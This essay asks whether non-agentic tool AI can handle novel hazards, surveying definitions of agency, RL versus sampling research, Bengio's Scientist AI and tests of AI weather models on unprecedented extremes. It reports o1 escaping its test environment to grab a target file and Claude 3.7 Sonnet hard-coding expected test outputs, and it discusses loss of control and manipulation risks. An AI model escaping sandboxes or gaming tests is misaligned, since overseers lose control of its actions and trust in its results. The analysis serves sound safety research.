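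In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre defines Tool AI as any system that does not combine all three of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks systems with two of these properties have wider uses than systems with only one, but also carry more risk and would take major efforts to manage. General-purpose AI without agency needs both generality and intelligence, so by his account it belongs to this riskier group. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to argue that being a tool doesn't make something safe.

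He also wants people to stay closely involved and keep the key decisions. He demands a justified probability that an autonomous system will exceed its limits, following the practice of other safety-critical fields. That probability has to be very small if people use the system often. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding its limits on each task would have about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 tasks, assuming the tasks are independent.

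The best reason to believe such a number would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that engineers could prove simple properties of quite short programs, and he expected AI to extend this to much more complex ones. A proof would be especially valuable against novel hazards, because a record of past failures mostly describes ordinary conditions. But a proof is reliable only if its assumptions are true, and it covers only properties that someone has stated precisely.

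### Measuring agency by degrees

Since 2023 several groups have stopped looking for a single boundary. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- *Underspecification:* it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- *Directness of impact:* it affects the world without a person in between.
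- *Goal-directedness:* it behaves as if someone designed it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning:* it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Someone who uses a search engine for a literature review, for example, has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write up the results. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest.

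Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they use in a sense closest to directness of impact. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but do only what their makers intended, so Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but not agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works on the subject, draws on a different definition from an older textbook, in which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own observation and learning. By that definition, a robot that follows a fixed program unattended for a year has little autonomy.

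*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven earlier definitions of an agent and proposes four scales, each from 0 to 5, for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The autonomy scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, ranges from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that needs no oversight. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its surroundings and on whether those surroundings are simulated, "mediated" (the system can affect the real world only through people) or physical.

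Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo an efficacy score of 1 because it can change nothing except a game. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without access to tools, gets 2 because it can influence what people think and decide, and a Waymo driverless car gets 4. On their scale, a system that has to act through people scores only one level lower than one with the same degree of direct influence, so a system with comprehensive influence over human decisions would score as high as the car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that these levels are rough judgements, but they support Yudkowsky's point that a human intermediary reduces the danger without removing it.

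The goal complexity scale measures how complicated a task a system can handle, so a good research tool could score highly without having any aims of its own. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 3 and AlphaGo only 2, although AlphaGo selects every move to win and the chatbot has no comparable objective. Generality seems largely separate from autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on all three, but both score 3 for generality.

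Neither scheme has become standard. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) reports that no definition of an AI agent is widely accepted and adopts the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions.

The most useful account for the middle path is probably *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which describes three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system, goal-directedness is its tendency to favour one outcome over another when all else is equal, and intelligence is its ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing.

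The difference between a tool and an agent can be small. Bengio and colleagues say a classifier, which sorts things such as medical images into categories, isn't goal-directed if its training rewards only accurate probabilities. But it has a preference if its developers artificially give one category twice the weight of another. The researchers apply the same reasoning to language models. A model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals, but developers typically give it some when they train it to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly.

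Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act, so removing any one of these would prevent most loss-of-control risks. People want the system for its intelligence, so developers would have to remove its goals, restrict its actions, or do both, as the proposed Scientist AI would. None of this would stop someone from deliberately using the system to cause harm.

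### Three meanings of "non-agentic"

In these accounts, "non-agentic" and similar words have at least three meanings: the system has no means of acting, it has no goals over outcomes, or it does not run unsupervised for long periods. The table applies each meaning to six cases.

| System | Can it act? | Does it have goals over outcomes? | Does it run unsupervised for long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Only through drivers | No, unless it picks routes to steer traffic | No |
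| Weather model | Only through people who use the forecast | No | Yes |
| Chatbot asked for a plan | Only through the reader | Possibly, as a result of training | No |
| Model that chooses its own literature searches | It can send queries | Possibly, as a result of training | Usually not |
| Predictor in a loop | It can do whatever the surrounding software allows | The whole system does | It can |
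| Google's Co-Scientist | It can search and use software tools | Unclear | For part of the work |

The weather model shows why unsupervised operation is a poor test of agency by itself. Forecasting centres run these models automatically several times a day, yet the models aren't generally considered agents. *Superintelligence 15* calls such systems "autonomous tools" and gives the example of an AI that continually reads scientific papers and turns them into books without trying to bring about any particular result. Unlike weather forecasts, election forecasts can change the outcome they predict. If a developer rewarded a model for the accuracy of its published election forecasts, training might favour forecasts that helped to make themselves true.

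A route planner has a similar problem when many people use it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, points out that drivers who follow the same recommendations change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. This effect alone doesn't give the planner a goal. A commenter on *Superintelligence 16* imagines a later version that sends drivers on different routes and learns from their movements how to reduce congestion. It would still be a tool by Karnofsky's definition because it would only display routes, but it would choose which routes to display in order to influence traffic.

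The definitions differ more on the chatbot. If a health official asks it for a vaccination plan, it is a tool by Karnofsky's test, because it displays the plan and stops. Bengio and colleagues would also ask how it learned to answer. Training on people's ratings could make it tend to write whatever earns approval, which is not always the best plan.

A model that chooses its own literature searches is acting, but Karnofsky would allow that, provided the searches come from a safe, predetermined set of actions. Searches have fewer effects than sending emails or ordering chemicals, but they can still reveal confidential information to whoever runs the search service.

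The predictor in a loop is the most important case for the middle path. A scaffold is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and connects it to memory, tools or other models. Such a program might query a predictor about what a skilled chemist would do next to make a certain compound, send the answer to laboratory equipment, add the result to the next query, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn even their Scientist AI into an agent this way, intentionally or not. The predictor would be unchanged, but the combination of predictor, software and equipment would pursue a goal. Karnofsky relied on a programmer being able to replace "execute" with "display", but someone else can reverse that change.

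Google introduced Co-Scientist in 2025 and calls it a multi-agent system. A scientist enters a research goal in ordinary language, and several AI components search the literature, then propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Scientists decide which ideas to pursue and run the experiments. Of the characteristics that Chan and colleagues list, Co-Scientist has a good deal of underspecification, since nobody tells it how to reach a hypothesis, but little directness of impact. Google uses the word "agent" to describe how the parts divide the work, so the word is weak evidence of whether the whole system is trying to change anything outside the computer.

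### A working definition

A definition based on goals best fits the middle path. A non-agentic system, or tool AI, returns information or designs on request and does not select its outputs to bring about outcomes in the world. An agent selects and carries out actions over many steps to achieve a goal. Both definitions apply to the whole system, including any scaffold, so the same predictor can be a tool in one setting and part of an agent in another.

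Goals are preferable to action or unsupervised time as a test. A ban on all action would exclude harmless literature searches and still miss a system that manipulates its readers. A limit on unsupervised time would exclude weather models. A system that favours some outcomes over others may have a reason to mislead people or resist their corrections, and avoiding that is the main purpose of the middle path. A tool in this sense can still be dangerous, because the definition doesn't rule out honest mistakes like the one in Yudkowsky's protein example.

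The distinction between agents and tools also has to allow for planning. A route planner can be a tool even though it ranks routes by what would happen if someone drove them, as long as it shows that ranking regardless of how the driver will respond. Suppose a driver always takes the second route on the list. A tool would still put the fastest route first, while a system that chose its display to get this driver home quickly would put it second.

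The same test is harder to apply to explanations. A good explanation depends on the reader, and a system that uses simpler words for a child is choosing its output to produce understanding, which is an outcome in the world. It seems reasonable to let a tool adapt its wording but not its conclusions. That rule may not prevent manipulation, though, because even a true statement can be manipulative if the system picks it for its effect, as Yudkowsky's disease example shows.

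The definition also doesn't settle whether some existing systems are agents or tools. Chatbots trained on human approval may select their answers partly for the reader's reaction, and the extent has to be determined for each model. Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses by how well they survive criticism, which seems tool-like, but its language models were trained similarly. A model that runs a few searches before it answers is close enough to a tool for most purposes. If it searched for weeks and revised its own plan along the way, it would be much closer to an agent, but no obvious number of steps marks the boundary.

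It can also be difficult to tell whether a system is an agent or a tool. Two systems could give identical answers for a long time, even if only one was choosing its answers for their effects. Researchers could get some evidence by telling a system that its reader will react differently and checking whether its conclusions change, but this evidence would be weaker for a system capable enough to recognise the test.

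## Whether broad capability requires agency

The second premise of the middle path has two parts because agency can enter an AI system at two stages. During training, developers may reward a system for the results of what it does, which may lead it to acquire goals. In use, the system may choose and carry out actions. AlphaGo had agency at both stages, since it learned partly by playing to win and then played to win against human champions. A chatbot that answers one question and stops may have agency only from training. A purely non-agentic system would need to avoid agency at both stages. People can see and limit what a system does in use fairly easily, but goals acquired in training are much harder to detect.

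### Gwern's argument about intelligence

One objection to tool AIs is commercial, that customers will pay more for a system that does the whole job. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will also be better at inference, which is the work people want tools for. He reasons that an agent can always act as a tool by declining to take actions, so it does at least as well as a tool, and better when acting helps. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time left to benefit from exploring.

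The longer form of the argument lists actions that make a system more capable. A neural network can concentrate on the most relevant parts of its input, spend longer on harder questions, or look things up in a memory. During training, it could pick the examples that would teach it most. A network that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat would learn most from more photos of cats. Software can also search for better network designs than people would find by hand, and a system can run experiments outside the computer. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it better than any human, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in those games.

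Gwern thinks choice matters this much because a model learns almost nothing from most data. If it already predicts some kind of case well, more examples of that kind add very little, while a single example of an unfamiliar kind may add a great deal. Records of expert work also rarely show what happens after the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them. A model that learns only from those records may therefore go badly wrong outside routine use, which is a serious worry for anyone who wants a tool to help with novel hazards.

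However, most of the actions on Gwern's list don't make a system an agent in the sense that matters for the middle path. For example, every modern language model concentrates on particular parts of a sentence, but this isn't an attempt to change anything outside the computer. Gwern would answer that layers, rather than a sharp boundary, separate a program from its surroundings, and that a program can do more if it controls more of them. That seems true, but developers and users can still decide how many layers a program controls.

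The near-proof also compares an agent with a tool that works alone. On the middle path, people use the tool and can run experiments too, so the relevant comparison is between an agent and a person with a tool. The person's freedom to act makes up for at least some of what the tool lacks.

### Finding a dose

Suppose doctors want the lowest dose of a new drug that stops an infection. They have 1,024 doses to choose from. They know the highest one works, and that if a dose works, every larger dose does too. Each test shows whether one dose works.

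They might start with dose 512. If it works, the answer is between 1 and 512, and if it fails, the answer is between 513 and 1,024. Either way, 512 candidates remain. The second test can halve these to 256, the third to 128, and so on. After 10 tests, only one candidate is left, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Now suppose the doctors have to choose all 10 doses before they see any results. The best they can do is space them evenly, which divides the range into 11 stretches. The results show which stretch contains the right dose, but that leaves about 93 candidates. To be certain of finding the exact dose this way, they would need 1,023 tests.

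More generally, n tests leave about N/2ⁿ of N candidates if the doctors choose each test based on the last result, and about N/(n + 1) if they choose all the tests in advance. To bring the error below a small ε, they need a number of tests proportional to log(1/ε) in the first case and 1/ε in the second. Gwern cites this result as an example of how much a system can gain by choosing its own data.

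The large gain comes from using each result to choose the next test, and a doctor can do this with a tool. The doctor reports that dose 512 failed and asks what to try next, the model suggests 768, and the doctor decides whether to test it. Ten such exchanges find the dose. The model needs no memory, because the doctor can include the earlier results in each question. It also needs no preference about where the threshold lies, because it can choose each test with a fixed rule, which is to split the remaining candidates evenly. If developers rewarded the model for finishing trials quickly, however, it might learn to announce an answer too early.

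Having a person approve each test slows the work, but how much depends on how long the tests take. If each test takes a week, a doctor who needs an hour to approve it adds little delay. The doctors can also reduce the number of rounds if they can run many tests at once. With 31 tests in the first week, they could divide the range into 32 groups of 32 doses, and with another 31 in the second week, they could find the exact dose. This would take 62 tests instead of 10, but it would finish in two weeks instead of ten and require only two decisions. An agent has a much larger advantage when a test takes a fraction of a second, as in Go or much of software, because having a person approve each step would make the work thousands of times slower.

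The example leaves out finding the right hypothesis, which is probably the hardest part of dealing with a novel hazard. The doctors know from the start that the answer is one of 1,024 doses, whereas the researchers who studied the ozone hole had to think of reactions on cloud particles before anyone could test for them. Perhaps coming up with such a hypothesis takes a kind of persistence that only an agent has.

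### Whether hard problems require wanting

Yudkowsky has long held a view of this sort. In *Dreams of friendliness* (2008), he objected that even an AI that only answers questions would need a powerful optimisation process to acquire its knowledge and use it efficiently. His colleague Nate Soares stated the argument most clearly in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Language models at the time were poor at long projects, such as large and novel feats of engineering, and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares argued that these were more or less the same fact.

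Soares says a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He is describing behaviour and makes no claim about feelings. People might reasonably start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long projects in a complicated world run into unexpected obstacles. A system that reliably completes such projects must get around each obstacle and return to its target, which is the behaviour Soares calls wanting. He says this point seems almost tautological.

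Soares's second claim, for which he admits he gives even less argument, is that a system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it for. Similarly, humans evolved to want good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, which together used to lead to many descendants, but birth control now lets people satisfy those wants without having children.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument in online supplements to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* applies it to medicine. They allow that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without much initiative, if the cure is a fairly simple drug. They think curing cancer is more likely to need a system that understands large parts of human biology better than today's scientists do, and that curing ageing would almost certainly need one that is dogged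 and strategic. *The Road to Wanting* explains why training would tend to produce this kind of behaviour. A system with a model of the world and a way to search for plans will cope with more situations than one with a store of fixed responses, just as a driver who has learned the street map can reach more destinations than one who has memorised the turns of a single route.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* argues that prediction can't be kept separate from steering toward a goal. A physicist who wants better predictions may have to build an apparatus, discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. This matters more because two equally good planners can aim for completely different things, while good predictors tend to agree because they are checked against the same reality.

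The argument is convincing when applied to whatever solves the whole problem, but that could be a team. The persistence behind almost thirty years of ozone measurements over Halley came from British scientists rather than their instruments. Yudkowsky and Soares credit humanity's success in science and engineering to "tenacious individuals and institutions". They doubt that one mind could match humanity's overall output without some tenacity of its own. They may be right, but the middle path doesn't need such a mind.

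Persistence within the reasoning itself is a harder case. Suppose virologists ask a model for a complete vaccine design against an unfamiliar pathogen. To get it right in one attempt, the model would have to foresee many obstacles and revise the design repeatedly, keeping the same target throughout. Whether this is dangerous seems to depend on the target. A search for a design that meets a written specification ends when the model outputs the design. Similarly, a chess program that suggests moves can search very hard, though nothing in it depends on whether the user plays them. But if the model were trying to get the world's population vaccinated, its task would continue after it output the design, and shutting it down would interfere with that task.

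Training an AI to be broadly capable may also make it more agentic. During a 2024 security exercise, a server that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a way out of its test environment, started the server itself and obtained the secret file it had been told to find. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to be a hacker. Their *Aren't AIs just tools?* also describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. These cases are good evidence that rewards for solving problems can produce a kind of persistence the developers didn't want, but weaker evidence that developers can't get the problem-solving any other way.

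Models have become far better at long tasks since Soares wrote. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by the evaluation group METR (November 2026), found that public models had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the figure was about one hour. Soares would have expected this progress to come with more agency, and it did. But companies deliberately built agents because customers and investors wanted them, so we can infer little about how far they could have gone with non-agentic tools.

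### How much comes from prediction

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks tools and agents will specialise. He accepts that agents are useful, but argues that the best way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train very large models to predict static data. He estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computing in GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and that a light "adapter" on top turned the model into a chatbot. If he is right, most of a model's ability comes from a stage of training that never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

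Barak's figure is out of date, because developers now spend much more on reinforcement learning. It also measures spending rather than ability, and a final stage that takes little of the spending might still add something essential. Researchers can test this by comparing a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with the same model after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

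Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Each model attempted a problem k times, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure known as pass@k. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a problem has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128. The models with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

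Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the model trained with reinforcement learning had one for 23 of 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, and that the model loses some of those solutions in the process. So a good deal of reasoning ability doesn't depend on agency in training. But someone has to pick out the one good attempt in 128. They can do this with an answer key in mathematics, but would need laboratory tests for a new disease.

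Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get better single answers from a base model without an answer key. Their method favours complete answers that the model is likely to write. If the model would write an answer with probability p, they aim to choose it with probability proportional to p^α, where α is greater than 1.

This method applies the power to the probability of a whole answer, whereas the usual technique, low-temperature sampling, applies it to each word separately. Suppose one answer has a 40% chance, and three others, which share a different first word, have a 20% chance each. With α = 2, the method chooses the most likely answer 57% of the time, since 0.4² = 0.16 and the other three squares add up to 0.12. Low-temperature sampling would compare 0.4² with 0.6² at the first word, and choose that answer only 31% of the time.

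Nobody can calculate p^α for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything from there. The program keeps or discards the new version based on the probability the model assigns to each version, and repeats this many times. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model. Its reinforcement learning used problems similar to those in MATH500.

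| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The sampling method nearly matches reinforcement learning in mathematics and science and beats it in programming, with no reward and no action outside the computer. On MATH500 it generates about 8.84 times as many words and word fragments as ordinary use, although *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version that cuts the delay more than tenfold. Low temperature alone accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement on MATH500, so poor sampling caused much of the base model's low score.

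These results don't extend to all harder problems. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that power sampling beats low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suits the task reasonably well. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried power sampling on 2024 and 2025 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and found no consistent improvement over always taking the most likely next word.

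Zhang and colleagues then asked what reinforcement learning had added. Across 120 AIME problems, it had raised a small model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two disagreed about the most likely next word. This affected about 4% of the text and raised the score to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, produced about a third of the gain. When they fixed the same opening and used the base model's first choice at the later disagreements, the score reached only 14.7%.

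So the base model could do nearly all of the writing, but it made poor choices at a few important points. This counts against a simple reading of Barak's forklift, because changing 4% of the text almost doubled the score. It also suggests that reinforcement learning can add something small and specific, and perhaps people could supply some of it by other means, such as examples of good reasoning. Yue and colleagues found that a model can learn new patterns of reasoning from a stronger model's answers. But if the stronger model got its ability from reinforcement learning, agency was still involved at an earlier stage.

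Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable view of reinforcement learning in *ProRL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that the right training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The ProRL result is probably the best evidence that agency in training can create new ability, though it comes from a very small model that had already learned from a stronger one. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may come from the short training runs common at the time.

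The incentives that reinforcement learning gives a system depend on what it rewards. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that Karan and Du's target is exactly what reinforcement learning would produce if it rewarded a model for its own confidence and penalised it for moving away from the base model. The same behaviour can therefore come from training with rewards or from sampling without them. A reward for matching a fixed answer gives a model less reason to influence people than a reward for their approval does, but it is still not harmless, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shortcuts on programming tests show.

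### Mathematics from single prompts

The research on base models uses small models and problems with known answers. Much stronger evidence about agency in use came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt each. The Xena Project (November 2026), which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers included proof code that a computer can check.

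The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, producing a great deal of new mathematics with little direction. For most of them, a person asked a question and the model returned a manuscript. It didn't need to spend months pursuing a project in the world, recruit collaborators or acquire resources. This is evidence against the idea that original work always requires using a model as an agent. The model presumably set itself subgoals and recovered from dead ends while it reasoned, which is a fair objection, but that persistence ended with the answer.

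We can learn almost nothing from the manuscripts about whether such a model could exist without agency in training. OpenAI has relied heavily on reinforcement learning for its reasoning models since o1, and no system that learned only to predict has produced a comparable result. Mathematics also suits tools unusually well, because problems can be settled by deduction from the axioms, without experiments. A model can't deduce how a new virus spreads in the same way.

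### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio's Scientist AI is the most detailed attempt to remove agency from training as well. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the plan of LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build it. A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator estimates their probability. Only the estimator has to be neutral. If the generator produces a misleading argument, the estimator can reject it, much as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. This is a reply to the claim that choosing what to think about is already steering. The design allows such steering in the generator but keeps it out of the estimator.

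*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the part that assigns probabilities. The predictor's training data keep each claim together with its source. If a website says the Earth is flat, the data record that the website said so on a certain date, and the predictor estimates separately whether the Earth is flat. Only things like direct measurements and proofs are recorded as facts. A thousand more websites repeating the claim would teach the predictor about the people who write them, but would not necessarily make it believe the claim. This should also keep the predictor from adopting the goals it reads about, since it treats them as facts about the writers.

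Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers are not allowed to choose between two versions by comparing their effects. The predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own forecasts. For example, it could estimate an election result assuming that it publishes a particular forecast, but it would not be rewarded for making a self-fulfilling forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure accurate answers to such questions.

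Any agency is in a scaffold outside the predictor, where people can inspect it. The scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if giving it is too risky compared with saying nothing. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. Roughly, Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they score in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group at the start, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If, for illustration, R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because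 a difficult harmful plan would require many false answers that fit together, and random errors rarely fit together. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training rewards such a plan.

Both expectations are plausible, but nobody has measured either quantity in a working system. The theorem also assumes that nobody chose the training data to mislead the predictor, and it does not address misuse. The method for separating claims from facts exists only as a list of requirements. LawZero is still building and testing the components, so nobody yet knows whether this kind of training can match the best current models. The second premise is therefore much better supported for agency in use than for agency in training.

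Even if everything else worked, the guarantee would be limited for novel hazards because it applies relative to the conclusions that an ideal reasoner would draw from the available data. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether those data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data. More computing power would bring the predictor's conclusions closer to the ideal reasoner's, but wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate.

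Castle Bravo is a good test case. If American physicists had owned such a predictor in 1954, and its data had contained no evidence of how lithium-7 would behave, it would have forecast about 6 megatons, and its check for harm would have used the same wrong figure. If it was well calibrated, it might have reported more uncertainty than the designers had, and perhaps suggested measuring the lithium reactions first. That would have been extremely valuable, but it could have happened only if something in the data indicated that knowledge of those reactions was incomplete.

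The Scientist AI does not run experiments itself, so people would have to fill such gaps. They could include each new result in their next question, as the doctors did with doses, or add it to the data for a later version. For the ozone hole, such a predictor might have proposed measuring chlorine monoxide over Antarctica, but people would still have had to fly there to take the measurements.

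## How general models perform on problems unlike their training data

The third premise of the middle path is that general models can cope with problems unlike the ones they learned from. This requires both breadth, the ability to work in many fields, and extrapolation, the ability to give good answers under conditions absent from the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. A broad language model trained on all of medicine and chemistry may still fail on a disease unlike any in its training data. Newton's equations cover only one field, but they can be used to predict the path of a newly discovered comet.

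A novel hazard may require both breadth and extrapolation. Explaining the ozone hole took both chemistry and meteorology, and the hole appeared under conditions that the atmospheric models of the time didn't cover. Breadth is fairly easy to test, because examiners can set questions in many subjects. Extrapolation is harder to test in language models, which learn from so much text that nobody can be sure a question is new to them.

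AI weather models, which are plainly tools rather than agents, allow much clearer tests. Developers know exactly which years a model learned from, and instruments record what happened afterwards. Researchers can also compare the model's forecasts with those based on the laws of physics, which don't depend on past examples of similar weather.

### Storms missing from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet. (A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.) They trained the first on all the global weather data from 1979 to 2015. For the second, they removed every sample with very low air pressure anywhere in the tropics, which excluded roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the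 strongest classes. This shrank the training set by a quarter, so they trained the third, a control, on data with a random quarter removed but the strong storms still included. They then tested all three on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of Lee with each version, using five separately trained copies, each run from 51 slightly different starting conditions. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5 pressures, though about a day late. All 255 forecasts from the version trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, to about Category 3.

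This version forecast ordinary weather and weaker cyclones as well as the others did, so standard accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem. The forecasts also contained no sign of it, so officials who relied on them would have prepared for a moderate hurricane.

The model did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean basin. Whether they removed those of the North Atlantic or those of the western Pacific, the model still forecast that every test storm in that basin would intensify. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecast was about as good as when the model was trained on the full data. Strong storms outside the tropics, which remained in every training set, did not help in the same way. Sun and colleagues think this is because those storms get their energy from a different physical process, so their low pressure occurs with a different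 pattern of winds.

A storm over Dubai in April 2024 tested the same ability. About 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city, and the most in the training data for that area was 33. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that GraphCast had learned from similar storms elsewhere, rather than extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai. The researchers trained GraphCast further on data in which the storms elsewhere never produced more than 30 millimetres of rain, and left Dubai's own history unchanged. If the model had been extrapolating from Dubai's weaker storms, this should have made no difference, but its forecast fell to just over 30 millimetres. It still got the winds and pressures right.

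Translocation means that a model applies what it learned from strong events in one place to another place. It works for a regional gray swan, which is unprecedented locally but has a comparable or stronger counterpart somewhere in the training data, but it can't work for a global gray swan, which exceeds every similar event anywhere. For five storms outside the tropics that each produced more than 90 millimetres of precipitation in 12 hours, GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126. Part of the reason is that such models tend to smooth out small-scale detail, which developers may be able to fix.

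Translocation would be useful against some novel hazards, such as a mirror bacterium that infected people much as ordinary bacteria do. The tests are less encouraging for a hazard with an unknown mechanism, because the model failed even on Category 5 cyclones, which are only stronger versions of storms in its training data.

### Record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on heat, cold and wind records from 2018 and 2020. A record was a value more extreme than any at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each grid point and time separately. Most of the AI models had smaller temperature errors on average than HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range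 Weather Forecasts. But HRES was more accurate on heat, cold and wind records at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if each model had a soft ceiling near the highest value in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues expected AI models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (October 2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found the opposite for heat. They argue that the earlier comparison was unfair because its AI models learned by minimising squared error, so they forecast the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose a city's record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 70% chance of reaching 36 °C and a 30% chance of reaching 42 °C. The mean is 37.8 °C, so a model that forecasts the mean won't predict a record, even if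 it has learned the odds perfectly. HRES runs a single simulation of the weather, so it can forecast 42 °C.

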